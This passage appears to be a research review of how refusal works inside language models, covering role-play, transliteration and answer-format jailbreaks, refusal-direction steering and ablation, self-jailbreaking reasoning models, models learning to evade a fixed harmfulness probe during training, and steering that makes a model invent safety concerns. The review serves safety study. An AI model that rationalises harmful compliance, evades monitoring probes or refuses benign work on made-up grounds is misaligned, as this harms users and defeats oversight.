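*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examines role-play prompts, mainly in models that use a running state in place of attention. Wrapping a harmful request in role-play adds a persona direction much like the one Zhong and Li found in Qwen, with a cosine of −0.30 to the refusal direction. Suppressing the persona direction barely helped, and 79.5% of the harmful requests still succeeded. Strengthening refusal alone helped only partly. Combining the two lowered the success rate to 17.5%, though the combination was only partly successful in a transformer. The paper's explanation is that the model rebuilds the persona from the prompt as it writes. Zhong and Li added their persona as a vector, which the model could not rebuild from the prompt, and this may be why they could undo it with one removal.

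The main evidence for larger models comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 240 questions in their default persona and in up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The Assistant Axis is the mean activation in the default persona minus the mean across the roles. The models gave harmful replies to harmful questions 0.5% to 4.5% of the time by default, and 65% to 89% of the time when a prompt assigned a persona likely to comply.

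Steering towards the default persona cut harmful replies sharply but raised refusals only slightly, and only in some models. The models usually still engaged with the question but redirected it towards something harmless. For example, when Llama was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of the vandalism it had suggested before steering. The small rise in refusals fits Zhong and Li's measurements in their two smaller models, where the Assistant Axis was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosines of −0.12 and −0.06).

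Lu and colleagues also tested whether distance from the default persona predicts harm. They had the model answer an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles, then asked it a harmful one. The further the first answer lay from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The particular role also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both lie about equally far from the Assistant. The effect of an intervention can also depend on the role. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), the same push along a preference vector raised compliance with harmful requests to 95% under an evil persona and 45% under the Assistant.

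To hold a model near its default, Lu and colleagues set a floor τ on the projection onto the axis v:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

The formula raises a projection below τ to exactly τ and leaves one above τ unchanged, because the minimum is then zero. Applying it across a block of layers cut harmful replies to persona prompts by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of ability. The blocks with the best trade-off between safety and ability began about 70% of the way through both reported models, Qwen and Llama. Because the personas came from real prompts, this result supports a late effect better than an added vector can. However, the researchers chose the layers for that trade-off, not to locate where the persona acts.

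### When the reasoning decides

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether reasoning models settle on refusal before they write any reasoning. They used four open models and 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt they generated five passages of reasoning, then five answers from each passage. Answers that shared a passage agreed on whether to refuse far more often than answers that shared only the prompt. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the written reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused.

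When the same prompt leads to refusal in some runs and compliance in others, a probe that reads activations at the end of the prompt can at best predict how often each will happen, because those activations are the same in every run.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point in the reasoning where the model decides whether to refuse or comply, using prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. They cut each passage of reasoning after every sentence and had the model continue from there ten times. In a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger model R1, the first few sentences usually determined the outcome. Of two openings with nearly the same meaning, one could lead to consistent refusal and the other to consistent compliance. A Qwen model also trained to imitate R1 showed the same pattern. In GPT-OSS-20B the decision formed more gradually.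 Its training in reasoning about safety policies might explain the difference, but so might its larger size.

Ablating a refusal direction made all four models comply more often with harmful requests, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30% in relative terms.

### Steering the activations and swapping the text

The written reasoning and the residual stream can each contribute to a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated their effects in the same R1-trained Llama, using 100 harmful requests that it always refused. They steered the model against a refusal direction taken from the end of the request, and independently varied the reasoning text. The table shows the share of requests the model then complied with.

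| | Original reasoning | Reasoning written under steering | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No steering** | 0% | 48% | |
| **Steering** | 39% | 94% | 70% |

With the original reasoning in place, steering reversed only 39% of refusals at the best layer. A direction taken from the end of the reasoning reversed a similar share, 43%. When the model could rewrite its reasoning under steering, the figure rose to 94%. When the rewritten reasoning was pasted into a run without steering, the model still complied with 48% of requests.

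With steering on, replacing the original text raises the share of refusals reversed by 55 percentage points. With the rewritten text in place, steering raises it by 46, so the two contributions are similar in size. They also reinforce each other, since together they reversed more than the 68% (1 − 0.61 × 0.52) expected if each had acted independently. The text isn't a wholly separate cause, because steering produced it, but once written it preserves part of the change after steering stops.

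Yang, Meier and colleagues also compare 39% with 70% and infer that the original reasoning actively works against steering. The empty cell in the table weakens this inference, because removing the reasoning might by itself change how often the model complies. This is less of a worry because Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found that cutting reasoning short made poorly aligned reasoning models refuse more, which would lower compliance rather than raise it.

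The 94% measures compliance, not harmful fulfilment. In one printed example counted as compliance, the model summarises some harmful ideas and then recommends studying computer defence instead. Replies were also hard to label. On a hand-labelled sample of 50, phrase matching found only 36% of the refusals, and a guard classifier agreed with the human labels 86% of the time.

### Reasoning that lowers the harm reading

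Yong and Bach (2025) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that a model's own reasoning can lead it to answer harmful requests even without steering. Chat models that gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT prompts did so for 60% to 95% after extra training on mathematics, code or similar reasoning. In 20% to 60% of those failures, the model had justified answering in its reasoning, for instance by assuming that a user who asked how to steal something was a security professional. When asked directly, the same models still classified 95% to 99% of the prompts as unsafe.

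Yong and Bach tracked two directions through the reasoning of s1.1-7B, one for compliance and one for perceived harm. Across 102 annotated cases, a rationalising sentence raised the compliance reading by 3.1 on average and lowered the harm reading by 2.9. As a control, they kept the preceding text the same and had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer rationalised. With the rewritten sentence, the compliance reading changed by only −0.2 and the harm reading by 0.1.

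The control shows that the content of the sentence changes the readings. It is less clear whether the lower harm reading then causes the harmful answer. Steering perceived harm back up after the rationalisation restored refusals, but Zhao and colleagues could make a model refuse even harmless requests by adding a harm direction, so refusals would be expected here even if the lower reading had not caused the answer. Rationalising also does not always lead to a harmful answer. After Yong and Bach retrained the model with a small number of safety examples, about 37% of its safe replies still came after reasoning of this kind.

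### Harm, refusal and mismatch

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (ICML 2026) examines GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model trained to reason about safety. The study separates three vectors in the residual stream. The harmful vector captures a sense of harm that is present before the reasoning starts, the refusal vector is of the usual kind, and the mismatch vector tracks whether the reasoning text is coherent with the prompt.

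The refusal vector separated the classes best of the three, but steering with it was brittle and made the model deliberate endlessly. A direction that separates classes well can therefore be a poor way to control the model. The refusal vector may summarise a decision that the model reaches through its reasoning, so steering with it would leave that reasoning unresolved. The harmful vector changed behaviour smoothly, though strong steering reduced the model's ability.

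Steering along the mismatch vector changed how much the model's response depended on its own reasoning. Steering in one direction made it comply abruptly, and steering in the other made its output self-doubting and repetitive. Changing both the mismatch vector and the reasoning text overturned refusals that neither change could overturn alone. The study therefore treats refusal in this model as an interaction between an initial harm signal, the written reasoning, and a link that determines which of the two prevails. This would explain why swapping the reasoning was only partly effective in Yang, Meier and colleagues' experiment. However, that experiment used a much smaller model with different training, and nobody has looked for a mismatch vector in it.

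### Readings that rise and fall

Two studies of R1-trained models report a sudden loss of the refusal signal, one at the start of the reasoning and the other at the end. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared these models with ordinary chat models from the same families. Both kinds of model showed a refusal signal while reading a harmful request, but in the reasoning models it dropped at the first token they wrote. Yin and colleagues trained a refusal probe and tracked its score throughout the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the score climbed, levelled off at a high value, and collapsed at the closing tokens just before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no collapse.

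These findings are compatible, since the signal can fall at the start, recover, and fall again. Both drops also seem to contribute to harmful answers. Starting the reasoning with a single safety-related word cut unsafe replies from 49% to 20% in one model and from 37% to 4% in another. When Yin and colleagues switched off the 3% of attention heads that most suppressed the refusal score, harmful answers fell below 10%.

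The high plateau is harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on the usual contrast, which confounds refusal with harmful topics, so the probe may have mainly detected that the topic was harmful. Weng and colleagues measured weak refusal writing during reasoning, which also suggests this.

On either interpretation, the score depends on which token a researcher reads. A high score in the middle of the reasoning can precede a harmful answer, and a low score at the start can precede a refusal, since these models usually open with "Okay" or "Alright" even when they later refuse. The reasoning also needs its own label, because it can differ from the visible reply. In one unaltered run that Yang, Meier and colleagues print, the model works through several ways to break into an official's email account, then refuses in the visible reply.

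## What differs inside when a harmful request is answered

A model that normally refuses harmful requests may answer one for three main reasons. It may not have recognised the harm, it may have recognised it without this triggering a refusal, or something may have overridden a refusal that had begun to form. Each should produce a different pattern in the harm reading at the end of the request and the refusal reading at the end of the template.

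| Case | Harm reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, answered | low | low |
| Harmful request, refused | high | high |
| Harmful request, answered: harm not recognised | low | low |
| Harmful request, answered: recognised, but refusal not triggered | high | low |
| Harmful request, answered: refusal overridden | high | high at first, then lost or without effect |

If the first explanation is right, an answered harmful request looks the same inside the model as an answered harmless one until the reply begins. If the second is right, the two differ only in the harm reading. The third is the hardest to detect, because a researcher who reads only the last layers can mistake a refusal signal that rose and then fell for one that never rose.

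Zhao and colleagues' clusters support the second explanation for plainly worded requests. Results for disguised requests are mixed. In *HARC*, harmful requests framed as role-play had a high harm reading and a low refusal reading, as the second explanation predicts. Requests disguised as computer code had low readings of both, as the first predicts. Requests that another model had reworded had a negative harm reading and a raised refusal reading, which fits none of the three explanations. *HARC* derived the harm direction by contrasting openly harmful requests with ordinary chat, so the direction may partly track blunt wording, which rewording removes.

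### When no refusal forms

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured how much of the normal difference between harmful and harmless requests survives a role-play framing. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same topic and form. If r is the mean difference in activations between the two sets without the framing, and δ is the difference with it, the surviving share is

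ρ = (δ·r) / (r·r)

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. In the late layers of three models, requests that the models stopped refusing under the framing scored 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Requests that the models still refused scored 0.26 to 0.30 at those opening tokens.

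The harm signal therefore mostly remains while the signal at the start of the reply is mostly lost, which supports the second explanation. The framing also removed a standard system message in every model except Gemma, but Gemma showed the same pattern. Requests that the models still refused had also lost about 70% of the difference, which is harder to explain. A low score at the opening tokens evidently makes refusal less likely but doesn't rule it out. Because the scores come from late layers, they also can't rule out a refusal that formed earlier and faded.

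Restoring the missing difference at the opening tokens brought refusals back, in some settings for every request. However, Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on the same requests they had used to compute the difference. In related experiments, shifting the activations to undo part of the framing's effect also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests, by 34 percentage points in Llama and 87 in Gemma.

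Changing the required answer format can also prevent a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. It compared the standard format, in which the model replies with only a letter, to open-ended versions of the same questions. Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused in the letter format, even on questions it usually refused when they were open-ended. The table shows how closely its activations at layer 11 aligned with a refusal direction.

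| Prompts | Cosine with refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | about 0.03 |
| Mostly refused WMDP questions, letter format | 0.035–0.038 |
| The same questions, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| Openly harmful prompts | about 0.34 |

Epifantsev and colleagues describe this as a threefold difference between formats. Measured from the harmless level, the difference is at least tenfold, since the open-ended questions lie 0.08 to 0.09 above that level and the letter versions only 0.005 to 0.008. But format alone might shift all the cosines, so comparisons within a format are more reliable. Among open-ended questions, the cosine rises with how often Llama refuses the question, while in the letter format it is about the same for every question.

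They also translated the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In the open-ended format, the probability of the word that usually begins a refusal grew gradually from around layer 11. In the letter format, it stayed near zero at every layer, while the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18. Removing the refusal direction in the letter format barely changed which letter the model chose. These results show no sign that a refusal formed and was then overridden by the letter, which counts against the third explanation.

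Epifantsev and colleagues argue that quickly selecting a letter suppresses the slower build-up of refusal. When they switched off the attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of the refusal word rose from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off random heads had little effect. But this suppression can't be the main cause of the low reading at layer 11, because the letter's probability jumps several layers later, the heads they switched off are in roughly layers 24 to 31, and later layers can't affect earlier ones. By layer 11, the requirement to answer with a letter must already have changed how the model processes the question.

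The study included no separate harm reading, so its results can't distinguish the first explanation from the second. The results were also much weaker for Qwen3-8B. Single-letter answers comply with the request, but they supply so little content that it is doubtful whether they count as harmful fulfilment.

### Degrees of recognition

A harm reading can be too weak to trigger refusal and still be informative, whereas under the first two explanations a model either recognises harm or does not. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) compared 23 languages in three models. On average, the models refused 88% of harmful prompts in languages with abundant text on the web, but only 44% in the six languages with the least. In those six, they refused about 10% of harmless prompts.

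A harm direction computed from ten well-resourced languages also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most. The separation was still good in several languages where the models answered most of the harmful prompts. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, and a lower score can mean that a model doesn't refuse even when the separation is good. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model refuses when the harm score exceeds 5. In English, harmless prompts score 1 and harmful ones 6, so the model refuses the harmful ones. If the scores in another language are 0 and 4, the model refuses none of the harmful prompts, even though the direction still separates the two groups perfectly.

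Adding the harm direction to the activations restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger addition, as this account predicts. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models represent the harm but fail to act on it. This broadly supports the second explanation, although a lower score could also be described as weaker recognition. The direction also doesn't isolate harm. Removing it eliminated most refusals in well-resourced languages, so the lower scores may partly reflect a weaker refusal signal.

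In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) studied text that is harder for models to read. He gave ten models 200 harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and English, and the same requests with the Arabic and Hindi written in Latin letters and some of the English letters replaced by digits. The table gives the average results (a few replies were unusable).

| Form of the request | Refused | On-topic answer | Off-topic reply |
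|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Arabic in Latin letters | 25% | 5% | 64% |
| Hindi script | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 32% | 9% | 58% |
| Ordinary English | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| English with digits | 48% | 0% | 52% |

Most of the lost refusals turned into irrelevant replies. Only 1% of all 12,000 replies contained specific, usable harmful content.

A separate test showed that the models could often read the requests, even though their replies were irrelevant. Bin Safi showed each model a rewritten request with four possible meanings and read the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters, so the model could not refuse. Qwen3-4B chose the right meaning for 78.5% of the Arabic requests in Latin letters, but it refused or answered on topic only 4% of the time when it received the same requests normally. The first rate was higher than the second in all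 12 combinations of model and script that passed a check on the test format, and it remained higher when the options for the Arabic and Hindi requests were in English.

The results fit a version of the first explanation better than the second, although Bin Safi calls this a failure to act on meaning that the model can recover, which sounds like the second. In this version, the model can work out the meaning when asked to but usually doesn't when it simply replies. A model that had understood the request and merely failed to refuse should have replied on topic. Asking models to rewrite the request in its normal script and then answer their own version increased refusals in 11 of 15 combinations, and the gains tended to be larger where that version was more accurate. The experiment did not directly measure whether the models registered harm internally, so this interpretation rests mainly on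 behaviour.

One internal test bears on the third explanation. Copying the last token's activation from a run with the normal script into a run with the rewritten request could restore refusal, and the activation from an unrelated harmful request worked about as well. The later layers could therefore still refuse when given a suitable signal, and nothing in the rewritten request reliably overrode that signal.

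Bin Safi also reports that refusals may work differently when a model reads the altered text well. Removing the English refusal direction reversed 29% of Gemma-2-9B's refusals of English with digits and none of Llama-3.2-3B's. However, the comparison with ordinary English is too unstable to establish a second mechanism. For ordinary English, the same removal reversed only 22% to 30% of Llama's refusals. It reversed 26% of Gemma's in one measurement and 93.5% in another, which used a neighbouring layer and a different scoring method.

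### Refusal held down or overridden

Zhong and Li's persona vector is the clearest evidence that the third explanation is possible, because it suppressed a refusal that earlier layers had prepared. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) looked for a similar effect in individual features. It used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation.

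About 99% of transcoder features are inactive on any one prompt. Some are inactive because nothing in the prompt calls for them. Others would fire if different, active features did not push them below their threshold, and Swain and Dutta call these suppressed. An ordinary activation reading gives zero in both cases. To tell them apart, they compute two quantities for a feature f:

drive = e_f · x

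suppression = Σ |w_sf| × a_s

Here x is the average residual-stream vector over the prompt, and e_f is the vector that the transcoder uses to detect f. The sum runs over every active feature s that pushes f down, with a_s for how active s is and w_sf for the strength of its push. A third quantity, criticality, is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when the experimenter sets f to zero, counted over refused prompts on which f is active. The final score, Counterfactual Activation Potential (CAP), multiplies the three:

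CAP = z(drive) × z(suppression) × criticality

The function z expresses a value as the number of standard deviations above or below the average of the model's critical features.

The CAP score can be high even when two of its three parts are low, because two negative z-values multiply to a positive number, although Swain and Dutta say that it is high only when all three are high. One Gemma-3-4B feature has a drive of −0.719, a suppression of −0.684 and a criticality of 0.717, which gives a CAP of 0.353. This is among the model's ten highest scores, even though the feature's drive and suppression are both below average. The residual stream already contains whatever the suppressing features have written to it, so the drive does not measure what the feature would receive without suppression.

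Comparing prompts is more informative than the score. For each of three chat models, Swain and Dutta compared harmful requests that the model refused with versions that an automated method had reframed until the model answered. Of the 30 features they report, 20 were less active on the answered version, and 19 of those 20 were also more strongly suppressed. In Qwen3-1.7B, the activation of the feature with the highest CAP fell by 80% while its suppression quadrupled.

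However, greater suppression doesn't always make a feature less active. In the base model Gemma-2-2B, suppression rose for all ten features tested, but only three became less active, perhaps because longer prompts activate more features of every kind. In Gemma-3-4B, the feature with the highest criticality was 16% more active on the answered version of the prompt.

A direct test of suppression amplified the suppressing features and left the prompt unchanged. At the strongest setting, the target features lost 42% of their activation on average, and 29% of refusals turned into compliance. Amplifying random active features from the same layers reduced target activation by 6% and turned 5% of refusals into compliance. The suppressing features can therefore affect refusal, but they may also do so through features other than the target, because amplifying them changes everything they influence.

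In Gemma-2-2B, restoring a single feature to its original level brought refusal back in only 27 of 182 answered cases (14.8%). Refusal in that model must depend on several features at once, or on other changes that the reframing makes.

Of the studies here, this one gives the most support to the third explanation, since it finds active features suppressing others that refusal depends on. But the suppressed features may not represent refusal itself. A language model that compared Gemma-2-2B's replies before and after ablation described several of these features by the type of harm, such as the disclosure of confidential information. If they detect harm, suppressing them would interfere with recognition, as in the first explanation. In Qwen3-8B, the features with the highest CAP even write to the residual stream in a direction away from refusal.

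*HARC* reports another possible override, in which the refusal signal arrives too late. While models were writing harmful answers to role-play and reworded requests, their harm and refusal readings were both high, even where the harm reading had been low before the reply. For each kind of request, the experimenters took the readings at the token where the signal peaked, which makes the signal look stronger than it usually is. The high harm reading is also less surprising at this stage because the model is already processing its own harmful text.

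The sparse features that Ding and colleagues found behind harmful replies distinguish those replies from ordinary ones. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) likewise argues that harmful answers depend on a separate mechanism, which can be impaired while the underlying knowledge stays intact.

### Training against a harm reading

If a probe can still detect harm in a model's activations while the model answers, developers could use the probe's score as a training signal. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, presented at ICML 2026, tested this on chat models that had lost their refusal mechanism or never had one. The probe scored activations as the model generated text, and training used the score to discourage harmful replies. A further penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

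When the probe stayed fixed, the models learned to evade it and still wrote largely harmful text. They shifted their activations across the probe's boundary, while harm remained linearly readable. A little algebra shows how this can happen. If training moves every activation x by −cw, where w is the probe's weight vector and c a positive number, the score becomes

w·(x − cw) + b = (w·x + b) − c(w·w)

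Every score falls by the same amount, so the probe can classify harmful text as harmless even though the gap between harmful and harmless scores is unchanged. A new probe, or just a new value of b, would separate them again. Low-resource languages in Aziz and colleagues' study show a similar pattern without any such training: their scores are lower, but harmful and harmless text are still well separated.

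Retraining the probe as the model changed, or starting a new one at every step, substantially reduced harmful compliance but made the models modestly less useful. The probe's boundary moved with the activations, so shifting them no longer evaded it. The models interpreted harmful prompts innocently or switched to an unrelated harmless topic, and rarely refused outright. A newly fitted probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer, so training had changed the response without erasing the harm signal that monitors rely on.

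A fixed probe can be safer when it only chooses between finished replies. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had the small base model Gemma-3-1B write several replies to each toxic comment. A probe selected the least and most toxic replies, and they trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. Toxic replies fell from 23% to about 14%, and new probes still detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.93 (0.99 when ten probes selected the replies). Using a text classifier instead reduced toxic replies further, to 11%, but made toxicity harder for probes to detect, with an AUROC of 0.77.

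Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on the probe's preferences helps preserve the features the probe uses. A simpler explanation may be that the probe's choices were all fixed before training began, so changing the activations could not improve the model's score. They ran each experiment only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

*HARC* uses harm and refusal readings as targets to raise instead of scores to lower. On harmful prompts, training increases the two readings p_harm and p_refusal until each reaches a margin m:

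loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

On harmless prompts, the method pushes both readings down to zero or below. It applies the same rule to activations during the reply, and recomputes the directions every 200 steps to match the changing model. It also includes ordinary training on written refusals.

HARC reduced the average share of harmful answers across four kinds of disguised request from 43% to 9% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63% to 13% in Qwen2.5-7B. Training on written refusals alone, with the same data, reduced it to 16% and 26%, but the models then refused 24% and 34% of harmless XSTest questions, compared with about 3% under HARC. HARC helped least with requests disguised as code, reducing harmful answers only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen. Those requests already had low harm readings, so the training had little signal to strengthen.

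## Preference probes and what they say about refusals and harmful answers

Internal measures of harm and refusal do not capture how much a model prefers the task it is given. A model that usually avoids a kind of task when it has a choice might also refuse it more often, whether or not the task is harmful. If researchers could read this preference from activations, they could try to distinguish refusals made for safety reasons from other refusals, and to explain why a model fulfils harmful requests.

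*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, by Oscar Gilg and three colleagues, is the most thorough attempt so far to obtain such a reading. They studied Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, both larger than most models in refusal research. "Preference" here means revealed preference, a stable tendency to choose some tasks over others, and does not imply that the model feels anything.

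### From choices to utilities

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier post from the same project, describes the procedure, which starts with pairs of tasks. The model is given two tasks, names the one it chooses and then completes it, so the choice has a consequence, unlike an answer to a hypothetical question. The tasks come from five public collections: real ChatGPT conversations, everyday instructions, competition mathematics, prompts that put values in conflict, and BailBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

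Each task then gets a number u, its utility, which the researchers fit so that differences between utilities predict the choices:

P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(u_A − u_B)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Two tasks with equal utilities each win half the time. A gap of 1 means the model chooses the higher task about 84% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 98%. The post used about 15 comparisons per task and concentrated on pairs with similar estimates, where another comparison is most informative. Utilities from three repeats of the whole procedure correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. By default, Gemma favoured mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests. Its lowest-ranked requests concerned bribing employees for leaks, inventing health claims for supplements and faking customer testimonials.

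Adding 10 to every utility would leave every prediction unchanged, so utilities have no natural zero. A low utility means only that the model would rather do most other tasks, and it may still do the task without complaint when no other is offered. *Social Priors* (2026) addresses this by also letting the model opt out and setting the utility of opting out to zero. A utility below zero then means that the model would usually rather skip the task. The paper's tasks were creative or tedious, though, so it doesn't show where harmful requests would fall on this scale.

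### From utilities to a preference vector

Gilg and colleagues then gave the model one task at a time, with no choice to make, and recorded the activation at a template token just after the request. They trained a linear probe to predict the fitted utilities from these activations, and the direction of its weights is the preference vector. On tasks the probe had not seen, its scores correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

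These high correlations could arise because the probes detect a task's topic. If a model prefers mathematics tasks, a probe that only detects mathematics will predict many of its choices. The researchers therefore trained a second probe to predict the same utilities from the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a list of numbers. The activation probes beat this baseline in both models, and their advantage grew when the test tasks came from a topic left out of training.

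The post shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The Gemma probe reached a correlation of 0.82 on held-out topics, compared with 0.63 for a probe on the base version of Gemma and 0.35 for one on a small text encoder. A commenter objected that an encoder with 22 million parameters was not a fair comparison. A much larger encoder came close to the base model's result. Evidently, much of what a chat model prefers can be predicted from what the task is about.

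Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change the preference and keep the task. One experiment used a prompt with a ten-sentence biography, in which one sentence said that the character either loved or disliked some subject. When the researchers compared the two versions, the probe's score rose most for the matching task, out of 50 tasks, in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Another experiment combined two preferences. For example, the prompt expressed a love of cheese and a dislike of mathematics, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. Changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in Gemma's choices at 0.88. A probe that only detected cheese or mathematics could not have matched the choices this closely, because the prompt doesn't state how to weigh one preference against the other.

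Gilg and colleagues call such a representation evaluative, meaning that it encodes how much value something has for the system and helps determine what the system does. They also found that a probe trained only on the default Assistant predicted the choices of six prompted personas better than the assumption that each shared the Assistant's utilities. The extent of this transfer is less settled. An earlier abstract described the representation as "largely shared across personas", whereas the October 2026 version says that some preference information transfers. When the researchers trained a sadistic persona into Qwen's weights instead of prompting for it, the Assistant's preference vector did not predict the persona's utilities (the correlation with its scores was −0.10).

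### Scoring answers to harmful requests

Gilg and colleagues tested how the preference vector responds to harmful fulfilment. They took harmful requests from BailBench and had a language model rewrite each one as a similar benign request. They kept about 500 pairs on which at least two of three other models agreed about the labels. They then gave the model being studied a reply that fulfilled the request, as though it had written the reply itself, and read the preference score at the end of that reply. They ran this test with the default Assistant and with an evil persona, a character who enjoys cruelty and despises constructive work.

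| Harmful minus benign, Gemma-3-27B | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| **Preference vector** | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| **Text encoder** | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Harmful replies scored far below benign ones under the Assistant, but above them under the evil persona. The replies were equally harmful in both conditions, so if the direction only marked harmful content, the gap should have kept the same sign. The text encoder's gap shrank but did not reverse.

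The reversal occurred only in this setting. In Qwen, the gap shrank under the evil persona but stayed negative. At the end of the user's turn, before any reply, the gap shrank without reversing in both models, and the text encoder separated harmful from benign requests better than the preference vector did. A smaller gap is weak evidence that a persona favours harm, because the gap also shrank under Aura, a persona that believes it has experiences of its own and does not enjoy cruelty. The score at the end of the user's turn can reverse in other comparisons. When a prompt made Gemma a compulsive liar, the difference in score between true and false claims at that position went from +1.9 to −1.84.

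### What happens when the preference vector is added

Gilg and colleagues also steered choices by adding the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. In Gemma, a vector about 6% as long as a typical activation gave almost complete control over which task the model picked. The post had reported a change of only about 17 percentage points, measured on pairs where the model was already undecided. The difference may be mostly due to the layer, since the post's direction came from layer 31, while a later sweep found that steering works best at layer 23 and hardly at all above layer 35.

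One commenter on the post suggested that the vector might represent which part of the prompt the next text will be about, rather than an evaluation. The probe is applied to prompts that contain a single task, so it can't be comparing two candidates for the next topic. The objection applies more strongly to steering, because adding something to a task's tokens could just make the task stand out. The paper gives evidence against a related explanation, that the vector makes the model obey its persona prompt. Under the evil persona, adding the vector to a helpful task led the model to choose that task, against its instructions. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't rule out every explanation based on salience.

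Steering had little effect on Qwen. The probe predicted Qwen's utilities slightly better than Gemma's, but steering moved Qwen's choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma, and steering up to 40 times more strongly made little difference. This result comes from a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen routes each token through only some of its parts, and other work has found such models harder to steer with a single direction.

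Steering at every token also affected refusals. The test used 20 prompts in five tiers of harm. A reply counted as compliant only if it contained what the user had asked for, so the measure is closer to harmful fulfilment than a count of non-refusals would be. Positive steering of 5% raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Negative steering of the same size lowered its compliance from 100% to 70% on benign requests and to 35% on sensitive ones. At most 4% of the replies were incoherent.

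When Gemma refused benign requests under negative steering, it invented safety concerns. Under strong positive steering, it began to express tastes of its own, and in at least one case it refused a task as beneath it. Asked to rate its willingness from 1 to 10, it answered 0 at the negative end of the steering range and 12 at the positive end.

The vector can also be applied to only part of a prompt. Nine long prompts contained an ethical problem within routine business, such as a finance chief who wants help with an email tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Each had a twin in which an ordinary detail replaced the problem. Positive steering on the tokens that described the problem suppressed the warning Gemma would otherwise have given. With negative steering on the corresponding tokens of the harmless twin, the model raised a nonexistent ethical issue 49% of the time,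 compared with 2% when the researchers steered a neutral passage of similar length. An over-refusal could start similarly, if the model assigned too low a value to one innocent detail. The negative steering result resembles what Daniel and Andy found when they added a "scam" feature to an ordinary request about payment, except that the preference vector supplies a negative evaluation and the model has to find a reason for it.

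### How it differs from a refusal direction

Subtracting the preference vector can cause refusals and adding it can prevent them, much like a refusal direction with the sign reversed, but the two come from very different data. Zhong and Li, for example, computed their refusal direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, whereas Gilg and colleagues fitted the preference vector to graded utilities for about 4,000 tasks, of which about 400 came from BailBench. When they retrained without BailBench, the new vector had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the old one. The vector's direction therefore does not depend on openly harmful requests, although leaving out a tenth of the data should not change much in any case, and the prompts that press a model towards questionable conduct stayed in.

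The two directions also differ in steering. Adding more of a refusal direction makes refusal more likely, at least until the text becomes incoherent. Steering with the preference vector can produce refusals at either extreme, with opposite stated reasons, and negative steering does not always produce a refusal. The vector seems to change the attitude behind the model's response, and refusal is one of several ways that attitude can be expressed.

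Ablation shows the clearest difference between the refusal direction and the preference vector. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the post that preceded Arditi and colleagues' paper, describes refusal as a bottleneck in which many kinds of harmful prompt activate one intermediate feature. Removing that feature should then prevent refusal, and it largely does. But when Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from Gemma at every token, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same, even at the layer where steering was strongest. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75% to 97% the same.

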